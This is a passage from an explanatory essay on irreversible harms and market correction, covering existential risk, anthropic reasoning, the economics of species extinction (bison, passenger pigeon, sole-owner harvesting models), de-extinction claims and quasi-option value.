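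Even a firm with unlimited money and perfect insurance cannot reverse some harms. Compensation can rebuild a burnt factory, but Boeing's $500 million for the families, about $1.4 million for each person killed, could not bring anyone back. The prospect of paying for the fish might have persuaded the paint maker to treat its waste in time. If a court made the firm pay after the species was extinct, the money might clean the river and protect other species, but it could not bring back the one that was lost.

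## Why does closing the guilty firm not repair an irreversible loss?

When the paint maker closes, people who paint their houses next year get better paint. But market correction changes only which firms operate in the future and how they behave, so it can help only if there is something left to benefit. If the waste has already killed the last of the fish, cleaning up the river won't bring them back.

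The closure may still do some good if managers on another river see what happened and start treating their waste. The amount of good depends on what remains after the loss.

### Final for whom?

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Bostrom sorts risks by how many people they affect and whether those people can recover. A stolen car is an endurable loss for one person, as a recession is for a country. A terminal loss kills its victims or cripples them for good. Firms and species can suffer terminal losses too, but a loss that is terminal for one of them may be endurable for the larger group it belongs to.

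When a firm goes out of business, nobody can simply "unbankrupt" it afterwards, as Stiglitz puts it. Market selection depends on this permanence. If a failed paint maker could reopen a month later with the same managers, the same binder and a new loan, its failure would correct nothing. Customers can endure losing the firm because other firms still make paint.

After one species goes extinct, people can still protect others. Suppose 100 rivers each contain a fish species found nowhere else, and each species has a 1 percent chance of dying out every year. If nobody learns anything, about 63 of the species will be gone after a century. If people learn enough from each extinction to cut the risk to the remaining species by a tenth, only about 22 will be gone. The lessons save about 41 species but don't bring back any of the 22, whereas an industry that loses 22 firms can have 22 new ones a few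 years later.

Deaths in accidents are also irreversible. The crash of a 737 MAX in 2018 provided information that could protect later passengers, but it could not save the people on board, and the lesson came too late for those on another 737 MAX that crashed in 2019.

Learning stops if a disaster kills everyone who could learn from it. Bostrom calls a risk existential if it threatens to wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth, or to limit its potential drastically and permanently. People usually manage danger by seeing what happens, limiting the damage and doing better next time, as they did with epidemics, car accidents and the disasters at Bhopal and Chernobyl. Bostrom argues that this approach can't work for existential risks because there is no next time. He adds that the institutions and instincts people developed for other dangers may not work well for these risks.

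The atomic bomb test of July 1945 has been called the first existential risk that people created. Some physicists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) describes how three of them were assigned to look into it. Their report found ignition very unlikely but called further work "highly desirable". The test went ahead, and scientists now know that ignition was impossible. Still, the people in charge had to rely on calculations, because an experiment that proved them wrong would also have killed them.

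Small risks of this kind also add up when they are repeated. Häggström considers someone who would accept a 2 percent chance that a new AI model destroys humanity. If developers applied that limit to each release separately, and every release carried the full 2 percent risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

### Fifty firms and one river

Repairable and irreversible losses are easiest to compare when the same accident causes both. Suppose fifty paint makers share a river, and each has a 0.2 percent chance every year of a spill that kills all the fish in it. Over twenty years that makes 1,000 firm-years, so the expected number of spills is two.

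If people can restock the river from elsewhere, the other firms can learn from the first spill. Suppose they cut their own risk by 90 percent in response. The expected number of spills over the twenty years then falls from two to about one. The first spill accounts for most of what remains, because it happens before the firms can learn from it.

If one of the fish species lives nowhere else, only the first spill matters. The chance of at least one event in N independent trials is 1 − (1 − ε)^N, where ε is the chance in each trial. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) use this formula in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* to reason about life on other planets. With ε = 0.002 and N = 1,000, the chance of losing the species within twenty years is 1 − 0.998^1000, or about 86 percent. Until the first spill, market selection has no accident to act on, so no firm has lost a customer or paid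 a higher interest rate because of one.

The result hardly changes if some firms are much more careful than others. Suppose ten careless firms each have a 0.9 percent yearly risk of a spill and forty careful ones each have a 0.025 percent risk. The first spill then has a 90 percent chance of coming from a careless firm and exposing it, which helps selection, but the fish will already be gone. Competition may even have increased the danger before the spill, since the earlier firms that skipped a precaution grew faster than careful ones until their accident.

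The calculation assumes that the firms' risks are constant and independent, that any spill is enough to kill the species, and that firms learn only from actual spills. Changing these assumptions can make a large difference:

| Assumption | Chance of losing the species within 20 years |
|---|---|
| Fifty equally risky, independent firms | 86% |
| Ten careless firms and forty careful ones | 87% |
| Ten near misses for every spill, and all firms cut their risk by 90% after the first near miss | 25% |
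| All fifty firms spill together or not at all | 4% |
| Each firm is 200 times safer | 1% |

The fourth row could describe a flood that overflows every firm's waste pond at once. The expected number of spills is still two, but they come in rare groups of fifty, so there will probably be none. This shared risk makes the average less reliable, but it can make a unique thing safer because it lowers the chance of any spill happening.

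Near misses offer the most hope, because they provide a warning without the loss. With ten near misses for every spill, the industry has about one a year, and the first probably comes well before the first spill. But a near miss doesn't lower anyone's profit, so the market doesn't punish it. Somebody has to notice it and tell the other firms, and those firms have to act on it. Discouragingly, researchers who had helped some Indian cotton mills found no other firm that reported learning from those mills.

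### What a clean record can prove

Suppose instead that twenty years pass without a spill. This record would not prove that the paint makers are safe, because it would have a 5 percent chance of occurring even if each firm had a yearly risk of 0.3 percent. By the usual statistical standard, it rules out only yearly risks above 0.3 percent per firm. Keeping the chance of losing the fish to 1 percent over twenty years would require a yearly risk of about 0.001 percent per firm, which is 300 times lower.

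Repairable accidents let outsiders check a firm's claims much more directly, but for a loss that can happen only once, such a check comes too late. *Quantification of Unknown Unknowns in Astronomy and Physics* (2022) cites work by Downer and Ramana on nuclear reactors, for which operators have sometimes claimed failure rates of one per million years of operation. The world's reactors had run for only about 15,000 years in total, so at the claimed rate the chance of even one accident would have been about 1.5 percent, yet accidents had already happened. Reactors may still fail very rarely, but evidently more often than claimed.

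A record can also mislead because firms that have fatal accidents drop out of it. Of the careless firms in the earlier table, 61 percent were still operating after fifty years, all with perfect safety records. An insurer that looked only at those firms would find no fatal accidents, however dangerous the business was.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that a similar bias affects humanity's view of its own past. If 200 inhabited planets each have an even chance of a giant volcanic eruption in the next million years, about 100 will have one. If an eruption kills everyone on a planet nine times out of ten, people will survive on 10 of those planets, as well as on the 100 that had no eruption. Of the 110 planets that still have people, only 10, or 9 percent, will have an eruption in their past. Survivors who judged by that frequency would underestimate the true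 risk by a factor of 5.5. If eruptions always killed everyone, no survivors would find one in their past, whatever the true risk. Ćirković and his coauthors conclude that nobody should have any confidence in estimates of such risks that are based on history.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this leaves out the evidence of survival itself. If the risk of an eruption were 50 percent every million years, a planet would have about one chance in 400 of surviving ten million years. If the risk were 9 percent, its chance would be 43 percent. A long history without extinction is therefore a reason to think that eruptions are rare, and Thomas shows that over a long enough record this cancels the bias. He imagines a Martian who would have been alive whatever happened on Earth. She could infer from Earth's long survival that deadly eruptions are rare, and people on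 Earth have essentially the same evidence.

Whether survivors are good evidence depends on how they were chosen. Thomas gives the example of a researcher who seeks out ten people aged 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet. None of them has had a fatal heart attack, but only because the researcher chose people who were still alive, so the tally is no evidence for the diet. If the researcher had chosen ten people on the diet when they were young and all of them had reached 100, that would be strong evidence. The insurer who looks only at old firms is likewise choosing survivors, and would learn the real accident rate by following every firm from its opening.

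Thomas seems to be right that evidence can count even if nobody could have observed the alternative, but this is still debated. Brewer and colleagues also count an observer's existence as evidence, but they combine it with the chance of being that observer rather than another, which can change the conclusion.

Even if humanity's survival counts fully as evidence of safety, it is weak evidence about dangers that people created recently. Humanity has survived for 81 years since the first atomic explosion, but if the risk of extinction had been 1 percent in each of those years, the chance of surviving this long would still have been 44 percent. Natural dangers have a much longer record. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) use the ages of planets and the fairly late formation of Earth to estimate that natural disasters permanently sterilize a habitable planet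 at most about once in a billion years. They note that this limit does not generally cover disasters that only new technology makes possible.

### Isn't every loss irreversible?

One could object that extinction isn't special, because no loss can be undone. Sunstein (2008) notes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that time runs in only one direction, so someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working can never get the working time back. Likewise, the paint maker's customers will never get back the weekend they spent scraping their walls, even if the firm pays for new paint.

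In that strict sense the objection is correct, so "irreversible" needs a narrower meaning to be useful. Manson (2007) separates its thermodynamic, medical and economic senses. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, examined 91 scientific articles that relied on the idea and found that only about a quarter defined it. Some articles called a change irreversible if it could not be reversed within a period that matters to people, such as a century. Others meant that it could never be reversed, as with extinction. The loss of a glacier that would take 5,000 years to grow back is irreversible in the first sense but not the second.

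A lost weekend is not an irreversible harm in the sense used here, because the next weekend is a fairly close substitute. Whether a harm is irreversible also depends on how many survivors are left. If a spill kills 100 fish out of 10,000, the others can replace them within a few years, but the same spill causes a permanent loss if those 100 were the last.

A permanent loss can also be too small to matter much, as in Sunstein's examples of a wisdom tooth and a very small forest with no wildlife. At the other extreme, people regard some losses as different in kind from money. Sunstein argues that people who object to the loss of a species mean that it is unique and that no sum of money is equivalent to it, not that its value is infinite. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) also counts a loss as irreparable when something can be done about it but not enough. The payments to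 the families of the people killed in the 737 MAX crashes fit that description.

These tests don't sharply separate reversible harms from irreversible ones. Sunstein suggests that the question is often how much it would cost to reverse a harm, rather than whether anyone could. The argument about markets doesn't depend on a sharp boundary, because the more of a loss people can restore or replace, the more good later competition can do.

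### Can prices act before the loss?

A stronger objection is that markets don't have to wait for an accident. The economist Richard Stroup points out that an owner's wealth falls as soon as a buyer or appraiser can see trouble ahead, so even a shortsighted owner has a reason to care about the distant future. Likewise, a company's share price falls when investors learn that its current actions will cause it problems later.

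Suppose the paint maker owns a lake where anglers pay $100,000 a year to fish. At an interest rate of 5 percent, a buyer would pay about $2 million for the right to that income forever. Dumping waste in the lake would save the firm $300,000 now but kill the fish in ten years. A buyer who knew this would pay about $1.2 million less for the lake, even before any fish died. The owner is therefore better off treating the waste, even if he plans to sell the lake tomorrow.

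Speculators can help in a similar way. Traders who expect a useful kind of timber to become scarce can buy it now and store it to sell later, whether or not they care about forests. This raises today's price, so builders use less of the timber and forest owners have a reason to leave more trees standing.

This works only if property rights are clearly defined, easy to defend against others and possible to sell, as Econlib's *Free-Market Environmentalism* explains. Without such rights, nobody's wealth falls when the danger becomes known, and nobody holds them for most wildlife. Somebody also has to foresee the loss. If neither the owner nor any buyer knows that the waste is poisonous, the price of the lake stays at $2 million until the fish start dying.

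The owner must also stand to lose about as much as everyone else does, but the owner of a judgment-proof firm stands to lose less. If each of the fifty firms on the river is worth $1 billion, its investors can expect to lose at most $2 million a year from its spills, whether the fish are unique or common. Bostrom makes the related point that markets are likely to do too little to reduce existential risks, because reducing them benefits everyone in the world, including people who pay nothing towards it.

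Speculators also cannot collect on bets that the largest losses will happen. Someone can get rich from a claim that pays out after a river dies, and trading in such claims could warn other people of the danger. If a claim pays out only after human extinction, however, it is worthless even to a trader who is certain that extinction is coming. That trader can borrow money and spend it now, but this does little to make extinction less likely.

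An owner or investor who wants to prevent the first loss by pricing it in advance also has to know about the danger before anyone has made the mistake. Alchian's argument did not require this knowledge, because some of his travellers were likely to pick the right road by luck.

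## Why can a profitable business drive a species to extinction?

The paint maker killed the fish as a side effect of making its product, but businesses can also destroy the animals they sell. Commercial hunters killed nearly all the bison on the Great Plains in little more than ten years, and many of them made good money doing it. This is puzzling because a business that sells animals seems to have a better reason than the paint maker to keep them alive, since it will have nothing to sell once they are gone.

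Economists give three main explanations. Under open access, where anyone may take from a resource, a hunter has little reason to hold back because rivals can take whatever is left. A sole owner has no rivals but may still earn more by selling every animal and investing the money. And a landowner can destroy a species' habitat without trading in the species or thinking about it.

### When restraint helps a rival

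*On the Economics of Extinction and Mass Extinctions* (Taylor and Weder, 2023) describes a typical crew of four bison hunters in the early 1870s. One man shot about 60 animals a day, two skinned them, and the fourth cooked and guarded the hides. In a month they could collect 1,500 hides worth about $3 each, or $4,500 to split four ways after modest expenses. A ranch or railroad job paid $50 a month. If the crew had spared half the animals it met, it would have given up $90 a day, and the next crew would probably have shot them anyway. The crew also had no claim to any calves the spared animals might have had.

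In Taylor and Weder's model, hunters take a certain share of the animals each year. The share rises when there are more people, when they want the product more, or when hunting methods improve. The species also has a minimum viable population, below which it dies out even without hunting, for example because the animals can't find mates. Extinction is certain if hunters take a larger share each year than the fastest rate at which the population can grow:

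fastest growth rate = r × (1 − v)² ÷ 4v

Here r measures how quickly the species breeds, and v is the minimum viable population divided by the largest population the habitat can support.

Suppose r is 5 percent and v, the minimum viable population as a share of what the habitat can support, is a tenth. The population's fastest growth rate is then about 10 percent a year, so a large population can survive hunters who take 8 percent a year. If farms replace half the habitat, v doubles to a fifth and the fastest growth rate falls to 4 percent, so hunters who still take 8 percent a year wipe the species out.

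Johnston (2005) argues in *The Rule of Capture and the Economic Dynamics of Natural Resource Use* that open access usually doesn't drive a species to extinction. As animals become scarce, each one takes longer to find, and at some point hunting is no longer profitable. The animals most at risk are those that remain easy to kill as their numbers fall. Smith (1975), in *The Primitive Hunter Culture, Pleistocene Extinction, and the Rise of Agriculture*, applies this to mammoths and other large herding animals, which gave prehistoric hunters a lot of meat for little effort and bred too slowly to replace their losses.

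A rare species is also in danger if hunters catch it while looking for a common one. Diners who order shark-fin soup mostly don't care which shark it came from, so Taylor and Weder treat the species as interchangeable. The recorded catch of porbeagle sharks peaked at 9,674 tonnes in 1964 and has been about 100 tonnes or less since 2015. The catch of blue sharks, which breed faster, didn't peak until 2012, at nearly 168,000 tonnes. The total catch kept growing until 2000, so it didn't show the earlier collapse in the porbeagle catch.

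### What a sole owner would do

The mathematician Colin Clark asked in 1973 whether a single owner would do better. Suppose a company owns every living member of a species. The animals are worth $100 million after the cost of catching them, and their numbers grow by 2 percent a year. If the company sells only the increase, it earns $2 million a year forever. If it sells all the animals and invests the money at 5 percent, it earns $5 million a year forever. At that interest rate, an income of $2 million a year forever is worth only $40 million today, so the company makes two and a half times as much by selling all the animals as by selling only the increase.

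Most species would do better than this, because a smaller population usually grows faster in percentage terms. Each animal has more food and space. An owner who sells some of the animals may therefore reach a point where the rest are worth keeping. If catching costs nothing, the owner should stop selling when

G′(S) = δ

where S is the number of animals, G(S) is how many they add in a year, G′(S) is how much one extra animal adds to that yearly growth, and δ is the discount rate, here the return on money invested elsewhere. If G′(S) is below δ at every population size, there is no point at which to stop.

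The table shows how many animals the owner keeps, as a share of what the habitat can support, under the standard textbook model of population growth.

| Species' fastest growth rate | Owner can earn 5% elsewhere | Owner can earn 10% elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 20% a year | 37.5% | 25% |
| 8% a year | 19% | None |
| 6% a year | 8% | None |
| 4% a year | None | None |

Clark's result therefore implies that slow-breeding species are most at risk. He speculated that a discount rate of 10 to 20 percent would be enough to make it profitable to drive the blue whale to extinction, according to Stier and Bishop (1976), in *Private Property, Market Trade, and Wildlife Conservation*. Many businesses expect returns in that range from a risky investment.

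The calculation assumes a constant price. If the owner expects the price of each animal to rise by 3 percent a year, keeping the $100 million herd earns 5 percent in all, as much as the money would earn elsewhere. But speculation can also encourage extinction. Ivory keeps for decades, so a trader with a large stockpile may gain if the last wild elephants die. *The economics of species extinction* (Fraser, Roberts and Brock) cites work showing that traders who can collude may find it profitable to aim for extinction.

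### Are the last animals worth catching?

Clark's result also requires that even the last animals sell for more than they cost to catch. Vernon Smith, who wrote about the mammoths, later published a model in which extinction could be the best policy for any species that grew slowly enough. Sinn (1982), in *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction*, showed that this conclusion depended on assuming that if 100 boats can fish profitably among a million fish, one boat can do just as well among 10,000. Sinn objected that the ocean stays the same size, so the one boat has to search all of it for a hundredth of the fish.

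Suppose a deer sells for $100 and costs $60 to catch when there are 30,000 deer, and the cost doubles whenever the number of deer halves. At 18,000 deer, catching one costs $100, so hunting is no longer profitable. Even if anyone could hunt, hunters would leave that many alive.

An owner would leave more, because each deer left alive makes the others easier to find. Clark's rule becomes

G′(S) − c′(S) × G(S) ÷ (p − c(S)) = δ

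where p is the price of an animal, c(S) is the cost of catching one, and c′(S) is how much that cost changes when there is one more animal. Since the change is a fall, c′(S) is negative and the second term adds to the value of keeping animals.

Suppose the 30,000 deer produce a surplus of 1,000 a year. Keeping one more deer adds 0.02 deer to the yearly growth, a return of 2 percent. It also cuts the cost of each catch by a fifth of a cent, which saves $2 over 1,000 catches, or 5 percent of the $40 profit from selling that deer now. Keeping the deer therefore earns 7 percent, more than the 5 percent available elsewhere. In this example, the owner would keep about 34,500 deer, even though the population can never grow faster than 4.7 percent a year.

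Sinn pointed out two exceptions. Some animals, such as the Peruvian anchovy, gather in herds or shoals, so they are almost as easy to catch when few are left. Hunters may also stop too late. If the deer need a population of 20,000 to sustain themselves, hunters who quit at 18,000 have already doomed them. A rising price can cancel the protection that rising costs provide, because some collectors pay more for rare animals. Fraser and colleagues cite a study suggesting that demand for rare caged birds, together with heavy habitat loss, could wipe out several species.

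*A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources* (Cropper, 1988) showed that an owner may choose extinction even at a low discount rate if the population is already close to its minimum. Suppose a species needs 1,000 animals to survive, its habitat can hold 2,000, and the number above the minimum grows by 10 percent a year. With 1,010 animals, it would take 48 years to fill the habitat, after which the owner could sell 100 a year. If each sells for $1,000 and money earns 3 percent elsewhere, waiting is worth about $800,000 today, while selling all the animals now brings in $1.01 million. With 1,100 animals, the wait falls to 24 years and is worth $1.6 million, compared with $1.1 million from selling them all now, so the owner keeps them.

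Therefore, if open access has let hunters reduce a species to a remnant before anyone gets the right to exclude them, the new owner may find it more profitable to kill the remaining animals than to wait for them to recover. But *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource* shows that a large enough starting population can make extinction unprofitable even at very high interest rates, if the profit from each extra animal falls as the owner sells more.

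In *On Conservation of Renewable Resources with Stock-Dependent Return and Nonconcave Production*, Olson and Roy (1996) modeled a species that grows slowly when its numbers are low and yields profits that depend on how many animals are left. They concluded that well-managed species are in less danger than economists had thought. In their main example, an extra unit of stock adds at most 0.37 units to annual growth, a return of 37 percent. An owner with a discount rate of 10 percent never chooses extinction, and stops harvesting altogether if numbers are low. At 45 percent, the owner wipes out a small population but keeps a larger one, even though other investments return more than the animals' growth at any population size.

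At a discount rate of 47 percent, only a medium-sized population survives. An owner with a large population wants to sell so many animals that the rest would be too few to be worth keeping, and so sells them all. The preferences and costs in this example are invented, and few firms use a discount rate that high. But it shows that a large population can be driven to extinction even when one owner has full control of it.

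### Why the market does not object

The company that sells its whole species for $100 million has made no management error. It has earned more than it could have by keeping the animals, so its lenders and shareholders have no reason to complain. Market selection may even remove an owner who keeps the animals. If a rival company has a similar herd and its shares are worth $60 million in total because investors expect the herd to stay alive, a buyer could acquire the company at that price, sell the animals for $100 million and keep the difference.

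Pricing the loss in advance saved the fish in the paint maker's lake, but it doesn't help here because the animals fetch a higher price dead than alive, even though everyone has correct information.

Even a patient owner who wants to leave as much money as possible to his great-grandchildren should sell the herd, because selling yields $5 million in every future year and keeping the herd yields $2 million. He would keep the animals only if he valued them for something other than the money they bring in.

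The sale may still be a mistake for society. Suppose 10 million people would each pay 50 cents a year to know that the species still exists. The living animals are then worth $7 million a year, $2 million from sales and $5 million from these people, compared with $5 million from the invested money. But the owner can't easily collect the 50 cents, because people who refuse to pay get the same satisfaction as those who do. Fraser and colleagues cite a model by Bertram and Quaas in which extinction is never the best outcome once the value of biodiversity is counted. That conclusion depends on how the model values the last survivors. In one version, their value grows without limit as the species approaches extinction.

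### The bison and the passenger pigeon

About 25 to 30 million plains bison lived in what is now the United States before Europeans arrived, according to Taylor and Weder. By 1865, farming, settlement and hunting for meat had cut their number to 10 to 15 million. The trade in bison products was still fairly small, because meat spoiled on the way to market and only animals killed in cold weather had fur thick enough for robes.

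In 1871, English tanners found a way to turn raw bison hides into strong leather, so hunters could sell the hide of any bison in any season. Americans exported more than 6 million hides over the following years. Many hunters were wasteful at first, and an army officer in Kansas estimated that they killed three bison for every hide shipped in 1872. After allowing for such losses, Taylor and Weder estimate that the export trade killed about 9 million animals. The southern herd was nearly gone by 1879 and the northern one by 1883. A Smithsonian expedition later found only about 100 wild bison on the plains.

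The price of bison hides barely changed as the herds disappeared, so it was almost useless as a warning. A hide sold in New York for $4.35 in 1871 and $4.51 in 1879, with no lasting rise or fall in between. American bison hides were a small part of the world's leather supply, so the slaughter caused neither a glut nor a shortage. If hunters had been able to sell only to Americans, the price would probably have dropped in the first years and led some of them to quit.

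An owner might also have got rid of most of the bison to make room for cattle, but no sensible owner would have let two animals rot for every hide sold, as the hunters did.

The passenger pigeon was far more numerous. Blockstein and Tordoff, in *Gone forever*, put its population at three to five billion, or about a quarter of all the land birds in North America. The pigeons nested in enormous colonies wherever the forest had produced a heavy crop of nuts. One colony in Wisconsin in 1871 covered 850 square miles and contained at least 135 million adults. There were always far more pigeons than wolves, hawks and other predators could eat.

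Commercial hunters had no such limit once they could find any colony by telegraph and ship the birds by rail. About 1,000 people hunted pigeons professionally at the trade's height. In 1878 they shipped 1.5 million dead birds by rail from a single nesting near Petoskey, Michigan, and probably as many again by water. Up to 10 million may have died there. A barrel of 30 dozen birds cost between $6 and $12, or about 2 or 3 cents a bird.

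As far as anyone knows, the species last tried to nest as a colony in 1887. The last reliable wild specimen dates from 1900, and the last captive bird died in the Cincinnati Zoo in 1914.

Blockstein and Tordoff argue that killing adults alone would not have exterminated the pigeons. Hunters also took the young from the nests and frightened the parents away, so for about 20 years, roughly twice a pigeon's lifetime, hardly any birds replaced themselves. When only small groups were left, predators could eat most of their eggs and young.

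Stanton (2014), in *Present-day risk assessment would have predicted the extinction of the passenger pigeon*, puts more weight on the harvest itself. She built 6,000 versions of a population model with different assumptions about hunting, habitat and breeding, and ran each 1,000 times. Only 467 versions ever showed the population falling to 1,000 females, and all of them included commercial hunting. Habitat loss roughly halved the number of birds the land could support, but made little difference to whether they died out. Disturbance of the nests mattered nearly as much as the size of the harvest, so the two accounts differ less than they first appear to.

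Even with commercial hunting, most runs did not end in extinction, and Stanton concludes that a less intense and less disruptive trade could have continued. In the runs that ended in extinction, the species would have qualified as threatened by modern standards for an average of 43 years beforehand. Its rapid decline was almost the only sign, because so many birds remained. Several states passed laws to protect the pigeons, but people largely ignored these laws.

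Bison and passenger pigeons both gathered in large groups, so they stayed easy to find as their numbers fell. Bison could recover from a small remnant because a few dozen can breed behind a fence. The Texas rancher Charles Goodnight kept a herd that helped to found present-day ones, and North America now has several hundred thousand bison, most of them in commercial herds. Some passenger pigeons also bred in cages, but in the wild they depended on enormous flocks for protection.

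### Can private ownership save a species?

The bison's recovery is good evidence in favor of more private ownership of wildlife. Owners can exclude other hunters, and they own the offspring of the animals they spare. Stier and Bishop reviewed this argument in 1976 and found successes, including private hunting preserves in the United States and deer farms in New Zealand.

Ranchers in Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, first kept wild animals for their meat and got rid of the lions and leopards that ate them. They then discovered that combining meat with safari hunting paid better. Tourists wanted to hunt lions and leopards, so ranchers started to keep them. The ranchers learned what paid better from their own accounts, so no official had to know it beforehand.

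People can profit from the vicuña, a small relative of the llama, without killing it. Hunters in the high Andes had almost wiped it out for its wool. According to Fraser and colleagues, its numbers recovered only after local communities received the right to shear the animals and sell the wool. A live vicuña was worth more to these communities than a dead one because it could grow more wool.

The alligator's recovery is harder to interpret. In the 1970s the economist Steve Hanke argued that the American ban on trade in alligator products was the most serious threat the species had ever faced, because it gave landowners no reason to keep the marshes where alligators lived. The federal government declared the species fully recovered in 1987, after years of legal protection and limited, regulated hunting, so supporters of either policy can claim credit for the recovery.

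Ownership works less well when the animal moves. A landowner who spares a migrating bird leaves it for the next landowner. Someone could in theory own a whole migrating population and rent land for it along the way, but Stier and Bishop thought the number of deals would often make this too expensive. An owner of the passenger pigeons would have had to negotiate with landowners across half a continent, many of whom considered the birds pests. At 2 or 3 cents each, all 50 million pigeons thought to have nested in 1878 would have sold for less than $2 million, before subtracting the cost of catching them. The Independent Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, has itself published doubts that a lack of property rights explains the pigeon's extinction.

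Owners also have to be able to protect what they own. Poachers in the southern United States stole alligators from private breeding pens. Legal trade in one place can make poaching worse elsewhere. If ranchers in one country raise leopards and sell the skins, poachers in another may find it easier or more profitable to sell skins too. Stier and Bishop feared the same for crocodiles, since leather buyers can hardly tell the common species from the rare ones.

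An owner who makes money from a species may not need its habitat. A farmer can raise alligators in tanks and drain the marsh. The alligators survive, but the frogs, herons and turtles that shared the marsh don't.

### Species that nobody sells

Most endangered species have no hunters for an owner to exclude. Fraser and colleagues conclude that in the vast majority of cases the main threat is competition for land and other resources. Suppose a farmer owns a marsh that earns nothing but could earn $200 an acre if drained. He leaves a frog that lives only there out of his calculation, because nobody would pay him for it. He already owns the marsh and everything in it, so stronger property rights would only make it easier for him to drain it.

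The Devils Hole pupfish, which lives in a single water-filled cavern in the Nevada desert, was in this position when Stier and Bishop wrote. Neighbouring ranchers were pumping groundwater and the water level in the cavern was falling. Stier and Bishop pointed out that private ownership of the fish and its land would not have settled who owned the water. Even if the fish's owner had also owned the water, he could have sold it to the ranchers.

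This is an externality, like the paint maker's waste, but it can occur without anyone releasing anything harmful. The economist Timothy Swanson extended Clark's model to include land. According to Fraser and colleagues, he argued that a species dies out when people see it as an inferior asset, one that earns less than they could get from other uses of the money or land. A species with no buyers is an inferior asset by this measure, however fast it breeds.

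Governments can change landowners' incentives by paying them to keep a species or by forbidding them to harm it. But a ban can backfire. If the arrival of an endangered woodpecker would stop a landowner from cutting timber, he has a reason to cut the trees first. Fraser and colleagues note that the American government tries to avoid this with agreements that protect cooperative landowners from further restrictions.

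### Is extinction still final?

Selling the last animals of a species would be much less serious if people could re-create it cheaply. In April 2025 the company Colossal Biosciences announced that it had brought back the dire wolf, a large predator that died out more than 10,000 years ago. It presented three pups and called them the world's first successful "de-extinction".

Colossal had recovered DNA from a tooth about 13,000 years old and a skull about 72,000 years old. It made 20 changes to 14 genes in grey wolf cells to make the animals larger and paler than ordinary wolves. It then used cloning to turn the cells into embryos, and domestic dogs carried the pups. Colossal says that grey wolves and dire wolves share 99.5 percent of their DNA. A wolf's genome has about 2.4 billion letters, so the remaining 0.5 percent comes to roughly 12 million differences, of which the company had altered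 20.

Many biologists rejected the announcement for that reason. Specialists on wild dogs at the International Union for Conservation of Nature, which keeps the main global list of threatened species, said the pups were neither dire wolves nor acceptable stand-ins for them. Colossal replied that an animal that looks like a dire wolf can reasonably be called one. But its chief scientist, Beth Shapiro, told *New Scientist* in May 2025 that the pups were grey wolves with 20 edits, and that nobody can bring back an animal identical to an extinct one.

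As of late 2026, no extinct species had returned as a self-sustaining population in the wild. In 2003, Spanish and French scientists cloned the Pyrenean ibex, an extinct subspecies of wild goat, using cells frozen before the last one died, but the kid lived only a few minutes. Colossal has said it hopes to produce its first mammoth-like calves in 2028. These would be elephants with some mammoth genes.

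The technology may well improve, and it could already help living species by restoring genetic variety that small populations have lost. But for now it can't restore a lost species affordably or produce a close substitute. Colossal had raised about $435 million for several projects by early 2025, and its most famous result was three modified wolves in a fenced reserve.

Restoring the passenger pigeon would take much more than a perfect copy of its DNA. The birds needed huge flocks to protect their nests and huge forests to feed the flocks. Fraser and colleagues add that people may value a re-created population less than the original, because part of what they valued was its connection with a place and its history.

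Money also affects which species scientists try to bring back. Colossal's projects include the mammoth, the dodo and the Tasmanian tiger, all of which attract investors and the public. A small brown catfish known from 18 specimens is much less likely to find a backer, for the same reason that nobody paid to keep it alive.

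## How much caution does irreversibility justify?

Almost every dam, mine and road destroys something for good, and a society that refused all permanent losses would build very little. So although nobody can restore a lost species, it doesn't follow that nobody should ever risk losing one. Economists have worked out how much extra weight a permanent loss deserves in one common situation, where people don't yet know how much they would lose but may soon find out.

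### The value of finding out first

Suppose the owner of a valley can develop it now and earn $10 million in each of two periods. Development can't be undone. If he preserves the valley, he earns $6 million this period from visitors. A plant that grows there has a 30 percent chance of yielding a useful drug. If it does, the preserved valley will be worth $30 million next period. Otherwise it will be worth nothing. For simplicity, money next period counts as much as money now.

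Developing now earns $20 million. If the owner preserves the valley for one period but learns nothing, he will develop it in the second, because developing then earns a certain $10 million, while preserving earns an expected $9 million. Preserving first is therefore worth $16 million, with $6 million from the first period and $10 million from the second, so he should develop now.

Now suppose scientists will finish testing the plant before the second period. If the drug works, the owner keeps the valley, and if it doesn't, he develops. Preserving first is now worth

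6 + (0.3 × 30) + (0.7 × 10) = $22 million

which is more than he gets from developing now, although the odds and the payoffs are the same as before. The difference between 22 and 16, or $6 million, is the quasi-option value. It is the value of what the owner can still learn, and act on, if he postpones the irreversible step.

The idea goes back to Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and a paper by Claude Henry in the same year. In *Information and the concept of option value* (1989), Hanemann worked out how it relates to the value of information and warned that some of the conclusions change if the owner can develop part of the valley. The argument doesn't require anyone to dislike risk, since the owner in the example cares only about his average earnings.

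The prospect of a test lowers the chance of the drug working that would justify preserving first, from 47 percent to 20 percent. But the test has to finish in time. If it has only an even chance of finishing before the second period, preserving first is worth $19 million on average, and the owner should develop now. OECD's *Quasi-option value* points out that delay gains nothing if the uncertainty can't be resolved.

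*Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) applied the method to a wild relative of corn found in the mountains of western Mexico. The plant is perennial and resists several major corn diseases, so breeders might use it to make corn cheaper to grow. Using partly invented figures, the paper put the expected future benefit of developing the land at $3.1 billion and that of preserving it at $0.76 billion. Developers should go ahead only if the immediate benefits of development exceed those of preservation by more than the quasi-option value, which was $0.33 billion.

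There are few estimates of quasi-option value based on real decisions. The OECD describes one for tropical forest in Costa Rica, where quasi-option value justified somewhat more conservation. It mattered considerably less than ordinary questions, such as how to count the forest's benefits to the rest of the world.

### Six million or two?

Books on business investment use a similar measure that gives a different number. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck (1994) compared the chance to invest later to a financial option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to buy something at a set price. Their option value is the value of the owner's best plan when he can wait and learn, minus the value of his best plan when he must choose now or never. In the valley, that is $22 million minus $20 million, or $2 million.

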